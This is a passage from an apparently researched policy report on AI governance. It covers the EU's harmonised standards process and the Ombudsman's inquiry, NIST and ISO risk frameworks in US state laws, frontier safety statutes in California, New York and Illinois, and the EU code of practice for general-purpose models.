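The Commission also defends a large role for industry, because drafting takes technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, and the boiler code shows that industry engineers can write a strict rule. But companies selling high-risk AI share an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet, and antitrust law does little to prevent a standard that is too weak for all of them. A large company can also pay several people to attend meetings for years, which may matter more than the overall percentages.

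### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on policy. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September (case 1974/2025).

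Anjinho asked the Commission about its statement to the campaigners in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She thought this was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers, and it reviews the results itself. But it said the technical content remained the standards bodies' responsibility.

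The Commission conceded less on transparency. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Officials said they did not have information on participants' affiliations. The bodies' code of conduct restricts participants who use what they heard in a meeting from revealing other participants' identities or employers.

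The Commission's legal distinction is sound, but it means that the public gets a right to see the text only after the decisions about it have been made. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on a draft. But the enquiry does not show who proposed a clause, who opposed it or what the committee rejected. Names can matter a great deal, as Hydrolevel found when ASME kept the source of the loaded letter secret.

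The Commission also objected to applying its expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This requirement would exclude everyone who works for an AI company and deprive the committee of much of its expertise. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against requiring members to disclose them. When California reprinted the boiler code in 1916, the list of advisers included the interest each man represented, and ASME still found enough manufacturers willing to serve.

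In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained despite the Commission's detailed answers. She noted that the Court of Justice had never ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

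European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, gave their work "meaningful substantive review" before approving it, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

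The announcement two days later emphasised those suggestions. Its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), does not mention that the Commission had won on the main point. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But the Commission has some leverage over both bodies, because it helps fund them and writes the requests for standards. It already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society in the AI work. It could ask in its next request for a public list of experts and their employers.

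In a statement enclosed with the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had already done more than was customary to inform the public about AI standards. They mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. These help people find out what the committee is working on, but not who is on it.

### Whether the drafters decided when the law would start

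The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the eight listed areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Companies complained that they could not prepare without standards. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

That November the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require the Commission to confirm first that enough standards or other aids to compliance were available. The duties would apply six months after that confirmation in the eight areas and twelve months after it for products. If no confirmation came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 in the eight areas and on 2 August 2028 for products.

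This would have given the drafters influence over the start date. If they had finished in time for the Commission to confirm in January 2027, the hiring software company would have had to comply from July. A further drafting delay of five months or more would have pushed that back to December. The drafters' influence would have been limited, because the Commission could have relied on its own guidance instead of standards, and the final dates capped how long compliance could be postponed.

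The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the duties in the eight areas to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for products to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the duties themselves did not change in the eight areas, and that a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned. The act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

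The committee's missing standards were only one cause of the delay. Companies can legally comply without a harmonised standard, so the EU could have let the duties start on time and relied on guidance. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act, and the Commission wanted to reduce the overall regulatory burden. Legislators who already favoured a postponement could point to the missing standards as a reason.

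There is no good evidence that anyone on the committee stalled on purpose. The impossible deadline and the unfinished law are enough to explain most of the delay, and many companies wanted standards quickly so they would know what to build. Still, a company can gain from delay without causing it. A firm with an expert on the committee and a lobbyist in Brussels benefits if the expert is slow and the lobbyist uses the delay to argue for a later date. Publishing the committee's minutes would make it easier to tell whether that was happening.

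The Commission could limit the drafters' power under Article 41 of the act, which lets it write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. Following these also earns a presumption of conformity. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning to write them at that stage. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, so the committee had a reason to write good standards but little reason to finish them quickly.

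*Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, argues that the Commission should use its power to adopt such specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, and that drafting them needs clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. Otherwise officials could swap a committee that has too many company experts for a process with even less outside involvement. They might also lack the engineers to do the work well.

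The Commission has since proposed reforms to the whole system. It counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications. The proposal would also let other organisations contribute standards, and Adach adds that it includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it is unlikely to help with the AI standards now in progress.

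Even if it took only four years, a standard requested in late 2026 would arrive in late 2030, when the AI systems it was meant for might be several generations old. The new fixed dates have at least reduced the effect of further delay to the standards already under way. If the risk management standard is not ready by December 2027, the company with the hiring software will have to comply without it, unless the Parliament and the member states postpone the duties again.

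## AI risk-management frameworks in American law, 2023–2026

NIST published its AI risk-management framework in January 2023, so when American states began to regulate AI, their legislatures could name it in bills without waiting for a standards committee, as the EU had to. Colorado, Texas and Montana all did so but gave it very different legal weight, and Colorado's legislators dropped the framework before their law took effect.

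### What the NIST framework asks for

In a 2020 law on AI research, Congress told NIST to write the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST calls this process consensus-driven, but it involved no vote. A company that disliked a draft could only submit a comment, so nobody could have packed a meeting as the steel companies did in 1980. NIST, which answers to the president, decided the final wording.

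The framework groups its advice into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, would govern by writing policies, training staff and deciding who is responsible for the software. It would map by working out what the software is for and whom it could harm. It would measure by testing the software before using it and regularly afterwards. It would manage by deciding which problems to fix first and whether to use the software at all.

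The framework lists 72 outcomes under these functions, none of which sets a numerical limit. The outcome for fairness and bias is that the employer evaluates them "and results are documented". An employer that found a large gap between men and women, wrote it down and kept using the software would have achieved that outcome. Another outcome comes closer to a limit, requiring that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation sets its own tolerance, whereas a boiler owner could not choose the safety factor in the 1914 code.

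NIST left the limits out because the framework is meant for every industry and because, as NIST acknowledged, experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks. It suggested that users write "profiles" for particular settings, such as hiring, and these could include limits. NIST also deferred evaluating whether the framework works.

Organisations may choose which outcomes to apply, and NIST warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist. This flexibility is harmless in voluntary guidance but causes problems once a statute refers to "compliance" with the framework. Baker McKenzie's *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* suggests recording whether each action in NIST's companion Playbook is relevant and how the organisation addresses it. That is sensible legal advice, although NIST says the Playbook is also not a checklist.

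ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is easier to audit than NIST's framework because it is written as requirements. An organisation must have an AI policy, assess its risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, which can show the certificate to a customer or a court. However, the certificate covers the management system, not the performance of any particular software. The organisation also usually pays the auditor and, as under NIST's framework, sets its own risk criteria.

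### Revisions since 2023

In July 2024, NIST added to its framework a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*. Those edits would be substantial because one of the framework's categories deals entirely with diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, including the use of a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. The outcome on bias testing uses none of the listed terms, so it may survive. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers version 1.0 and notes that a revision is under way.

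NIST has meanwhile worked on more specialised documents. In January 2026 it held a workshop on a preliminary draft about AI and cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, thinks this draft could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. In April NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, which NIST (2026) announced in November, is open for comment until 18 December. The draft calls AI "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term.

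An evaluation programme that NIST launched in July is the project most likely to supply what the framework lacks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models' performance in selected areas. But a poor grade would have no legal effect unless a law or contract gave it one.

### Colorado requires a framework, then drops it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given the frameworks more legal force than any other state law. It would have required organisations using high-risk AI, such as hiring software, to have a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, to carry out yearly impact assessments, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the software. A company would also have had a defence against the attorney general if it followed a framework and had found and cured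 the violation.

The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). By then a working group appointed by the governor had proposed a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). The governor signed it on 14 May.

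The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* names neither NIST nor ISO and has no defense for following a framework. It also provides that complying with the act is no defense to a claim under any other law. Commentary is inconsistent about how much of the old approach survives. FPF (2026), a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the defenses among the provisions removed. Fryc mentions that the working group had proposed deleting the references to outside standards, but still counts Colorado's requirements among those making the frameworks binding in practice.

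The new act requires specific actions instead of a risk-management programme. An employer must tell applicants that it uses software in hiring decisions. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain its role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by someone with authority to change the decision. The employer and the software's developer must each keep records for at least three years. These duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

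This is a loss for anyone who wanted companies to look for discrimination before an applicant complains. But a rejected applicant can check whether an explanation arrived within 30 days more easily than they could have judged the quality of an employer's risk-management programme.

### Texas and Montana

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review depends on a framework, because the company must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company that follows a framework but doesn't discover its violation gets no help from this clause. The protection is therefore narrower than the usual summary, which Fryc also gives,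 that the statute provides a defense to companies that comply with NIST's framework.

An employer might not be able to rely on the Generative AI Profile, because software that only ranks applicants may not be generative. The employer would probably cite NIST's main framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as "another" recognised framework. The statute leaves open who decides which frameworks are recognised, and how much of one a company can skip while still substantially complying.

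A 2025 Texas cybersecurity law for companies with fewer than 250 employees lists the accepted frameworks by name. Even so, in *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects plaintiffs to argue that a company must prove complete compliance. Ohio has had a similar cybersecurity defense since 2018, so rewarding companies for following a framework predates the AI laws.

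Montana's law applies only where AI wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires whoever deploys such a system to write a reasonable risk-management policy that "considers" the latest NIST framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. The policy is due "after deploying the system", so an operator could apparently give the AI control before assessing the risks. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The law misnumbers the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", which suggests that nobody checked the reference closely.

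Montana's *SB 212* (2025), which created this duty, sets no penalty for ignoring it. The original bill was much stronger and would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An inspector could have tested that by asking the operator to do it. Legislators removed that provision and kept the requirement for a written policy.

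Both states use dynamic references to NIST's work. In 1919 the Kansas court objected to letting a private association change the law this way. NIST is a public agency, but a federal one, and the White House has already told it what to remove. A president could change the text more directly than any company could, though people worried about capture usually think of industry.

### Bills that would go further

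Several bills that Fryc describes would give a framework more weight than Texas does. Washington's HB 2157 would presume compliance for those who follow either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's S 1169 would require a risk-management policy that conforms to NIST's framework or another standard that the state's attorney general chooses. That would at least make a public official responsible for deciding which standards count, a question most of the other bills leave open.

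Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from some product liability suits. To qualify, an AI developer would have to test its system and give the attorney general a data sheet on the system's training data, known risks and adversarial test results. A company that merely uses the system would only need a risk-management framework based on outside standards. The company that deals with the public would therefore face the weaker test, and an injured person whose claim the bill blocks could bear the loss.

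### Frameworks in court

A framework can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. Judges in negligence cases usually admit industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, although under *The T.J. Hooper*, following them is not always enough. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a 2000 South Carolina playground case in which an appeals court called such standards "often highly probative". In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court said that even advisory guidelines were admissible, though not conclusive. NIST's framework is also advisory, so a company could use it as evidence of care, and an injured person could use it against a company that ignored it.

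Product defect claims focus on the product or its warnings instead of the maker's care. Most states, but not all, let juries hear about industry standards in these cases. Fryc argues that following widely adopted standards can decide most such cases involving AI. That seems too strong for frameworks like these. NIST's is a process standard, so following it is weak evidence that a particular chatbot was safe.

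Following standards can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, because it suggests that the company acted in good faith. But Fryc lists three cases from 1994 to 2008 in which following standards was not enough to avoid them. In one, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, the company had followed industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned people. Plaintiffs could use an AI company's risk file to prove that it, too, knew about a danger.

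Fryc also writes that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but none of the cases cited supports this. The negligence and punitive damages decisions are all older than the framework. Fryc cites the only AI case, a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, as an example of plaintiffs bringing product defect claims. Elsewhere in the article, Fryc says more cautiously that the frameworks "can emerge" as evidence, which is a reasonable prediction based on how courts have treated other standards.

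### One hiring tool under five laws

Suppose a large employer's software recommends 30 percent of qualified men for interviews but only 18 percent of equally qualified women, though nobody intended this. In one case, the employer follows NIST's framework, discovers the gap in an internal review and fixes it. In another, it has no framework and fixes the gap after learning of it from a rejected applicant. The table also includes Connecticut's new law on AI in employment, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes.

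| Law | Employer with a framework | Employer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, if it had taken effect | Meets the duty to have a framework, and probably has a defense against the attorney general | Violates that duty, and has no framework defense |
| Colorado's new act | Must give notices, explanations and a chance of human review | Same duties |
| Texas | Probably no violation, because nobody intended to discriminate | Same result |
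| Montana | Law does not apply to ordinary hiring software | Same result |
| Connecticut | Cannot use the software as an excuse, but a court may count earlier bias testing in its favour | Cannot use the software as an excuse, and has no testing to show |

The framework would have made the most difference under the one law that never took effect. In Texas, a gap in hiring outcomes between men and women is not enough by itself to prove intent, so an employer is unlikely to need the framework defense. That could change if a manager had deliberately set the software to reject women. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 if the court considered the violation impossible to cure. An employer that uncovered the scheme in an internal review could rely on its framework, but one that learned of it from a rejected applicant could rely on her complaint as "feedback" instead.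 Texas therefore gives employers little extra reason to adopt a framework for hiring.

None of these laws stops a rejected applicant from suing under existing discrimination law. Colorado's new act requires courts to divide the fault in such a case between the employer and the software's developer. It also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. An employer could offer its framework records as evidence of what it did, but those records would not excuse unlawful discrimination.

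### Is paperwork a good enough shield?

Legal analyst Thomas Leithauser said in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* (Gross, 2025) that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations". Critics object to relying on NIST's framework largely because it is voluntary. Representative Kathy Castor, for example, argued at a May 2025 hearing that people need actual regulation to protect them from harmful algorithms.

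The hiring example shows why a framework can offer weak protection. The gap between men and women is 12 percentage points. If the employer had set its own tolerance at 15 points, it could have recorded the test, the result and its decision to keep using the software, all in accordance with the framework. The records would be accurate, but the software would still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

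But an employer with no framework might never have measured the gap. Once the tolerance is in writing, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer can ask who chose 15 points and why. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the company monitors it. These demands are much more useful to the attorney general if the company has kept records. If those records show that an employer knew about the harm and did nothing, they could expose the employer to punitive damages.

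This is a good argument for requiring companies to keep records, but not for giving them immunity for doing so. It also assumes outsiders will see the most revealing documents. Baker McKenzie warns companies not to waive attorney-client privilege when they take legal advice on AI risks, so some of the frankest assessments may stay confidential.

If legislators want to reward companies for managing risks, Colorado's abandoned defense was better designed than Texas's because it required a company to cure the problem as well as discover it. Connecticut's rule looks better still for hiring software. It directs the court's attention to whether the employer tested for bias, and because testing is only a mitigating factor, the judge can give little credit for a poor test.

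## Frontier safety rules: from company policies to statutes and audits, 2023–2026

The first safety rules for the most capable AI models came from the companies that build them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frontier safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. They describe how the company tests for those abilities and which safeguards it adds once a model reaches a threshold.

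The company that wrote a framework also ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the text. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anyone who thought a company had broken its framework could complain publicly but had no obvious way to make the company comply.

Governments at first asked for more promises. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 American companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds set in advance.

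The Seoul commitments were a strong promise on paper, but they let each company choose its own thresholds and had no penalty. Some of the 16 companies missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but by early 2025 most of the largest American developers had published one, which made it much easier for a legislature to require them.

### California's SB 53

The California legislature built on that practice in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators called publishing a framework "an industry best practice" but found that some developers reported too little. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked experts for advice. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

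Legislators narrowed SB 53 too. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions by regulation. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and only the legislature can change the definitions.

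A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters would pass the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

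A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control count. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its use of outside testers and the dangers of using a model internally before release.

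Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This resembles a dynamic reference, because the company's legal duties change whenever it revises the framework. But ASME wrote one boiler code for all manufacturers. Under a boiler law like SB 53, each manufacturer would write its own code and choose its own safety factor, and the state could punish it only for departing from that code.

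This gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. A court can tell whether a developer has broken a promise not to release a model that passes a particular weapons test, but it can hardly tell whether one has broken a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The company can still drop a commitment, but employees, journalists and customers can see what it dropped.

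The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute names no standard and does not define industry consensus. Unlike the federal definition of a voluntary consensus standard, California's wording seems to cover a practice that a few large developers agreed on among themselves. A company can apparently comply by saying that it uses no outside standard, but if its framework promises to follow one, it must do so.

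The fine for each violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, which is small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. A well-funded startup with a very powerful model and little revenue could therefore break those rules without risking that fine.

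Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for that reason. The overlap limits how much the law could improve safety at first, but a legal requirement makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon its framework when a competitor gets ahead. Unlike a voluntary framework, the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and prohibits them from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

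### New York and Illinois follow

New York's RAISE Act was tougher when it first passed. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Amendments in 2026 replaced it with text much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Illinois then copied most of California's definitions and duties and added audits.

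Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
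| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law firms disagree about New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap as $1 million per violation and does not mention a higher cap for repeat offenders. In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to warn an authority such as the police if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

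A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the state's RAISE Act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. California's legislators removed such a power from their own bill. The New York office might use it to incorporate a specific standard for frontier models by reference, as the Coast Guard does with paragraphs of ASME's code, but someone would first have to write a suitable standard.

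Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork. The first description is closer for a developer's framework, since one document could satisfy all three laws with small changes. California's text is serving as a model code, but it has no standards body behind it and nobody is responsible for revising it, so each legislature has to amend its own copy.

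Other states have considered stricter versions. Fryc describes bills that would require developers to put outside standards into their frameworks instead of just describing their approach. Some of these, in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, would also require a separate plan for protecting children. Like California's law, they refer to standards without naming any.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

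The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including following the developer's own framework. A developer could therefore get a clean report for following a framework that tolerates a lot of risk. Auditors might also be unable to measure that risk. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none, so the auditing profession and the first few auditors will probably settle what the phrase means.

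Developers choose and pay their auditors. The rules on fees and financial interests would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor does not need a share in a company to want to keep it as a customer, as the Building Research Establishment's relationship with Celotex showed. Illinois also does not license auditors or require them to pass an examination like the one California set for insurers' boiler inspectors in 1917. A frontier auditor who misses a serious failure mainly risks a damaged reputation.

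Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of suitable audit firms. Traditional auditors may know little about frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers. A shortage would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, but it could also leave a few firms auditing every developer by similar methods. A mistake in those methods could then go unnoticed across the industry.

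Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to copy it or take notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but can first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can also demand the report, but only in redacted form. If the redactions are heavy, officials may have to accept the auditor's conclusion without being able to check it.

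### When federal guidance can replace a state duty

All three states let a developer meet some of its state duties by following a federal text. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as adequate. A developer can then declare that it will follow that text, and complying with it counts as complying with the corresponding state requirements.

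Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance asking developers to report dangerous incidents within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services could designate that guidance by regulation, because ten days is stricter than the state's 15-day deadline and the guidance does not have to be mandatory. A developer that then declared it would follow the guidance would violate California law if it missed the ten-day deadline.

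New York and Illinois would probably have to reject the same guidance, because a ten-day deadline is not "substantially equivalent" to a 72-hour one. New York also requires developers that choose federal reporting to send the state copies of their reports, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In both California and New York, a federal text can replace only the duty to report incidents, so a company that used it would still have to publish and follow a framework.

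Illinois allows a federal text to replace much more, but sets more conditions. The text must have incident-reporting rules equivalent to the state's, address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A developer that meets the federal standards counts as complying with the whole Illinois act "to the extent" that it meets them.

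A weak federal text could fail these tests, for example by having no audits, but none of the conditions mentions a published framework or whistleblower protection. A federal document might set a 72-hour deadline and require strict but secret audits, yet let each developer keep its safety policy private. The Illinois agency could refuse to designate that document because it did not address risks in an equivalent way, or designate it and insist that the duty to publish still applied. A developer could argue that "this Act" means the whole act. The wording supports either reading, so the outcome depends largely on the officials who decide.

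Those officials may face federal pressure. An executive order from late 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the California and New York laws as possible targets. The president has also asked for federal legislation to override state rules on developing AI. An executive order cannot override those rules by itself, but a state that feared a lawsuit or losing federal money might become less demanding about equivalence.

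Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses letting companies comply by following federal rules could help the state laws survive. A court is less likely to find that a state law conflicts with a federal one if companies can satisfy both by following one set of rules. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly barred states from regulating frontier models, and SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law in that case.

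Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with some of its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the EU's code of practice.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, took effect in August 2025. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duties are broad, so the EU arranged for a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

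The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks a company to write a framework, as the American laws do, but is more specific about what follows:

1. The company identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
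2. It tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.
5. It reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The third step leaves the most important judgment to the company, as NIST's framework does with risk tolerance. But under the code, a public authority sees the criteria, the test results and the reasoning, and can dispute them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

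The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, and they took comments from companies, campaigners and others in plenary sessions and workshops. It also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, CEPS, to support the drafting. Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies.

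Wavestone had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work, so the campaigners argued that the Commission should have rejected both firms. They had also claimed that big technology companies had better access to the drafting than others and used it to weaken the rules. The Commission denied this.

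The complaint shows a real conflict of interest but does not identify a clause that either consultancy changed. The experts controlled the text, and technology companies complained that the drafts were too restrictive. Even so, a consultant who summarises thousands of comments can influence which ones the experts notice. The campaigners could find out who the consultants were and who else they worked for, whereas they had to guess who employed the members of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's harmonised standards.

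Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show some other way of meeting the duties behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

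Following the code still does not create a presumption of conformity. The act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance, but in a dispute a company could offer its adherence only as evidence.

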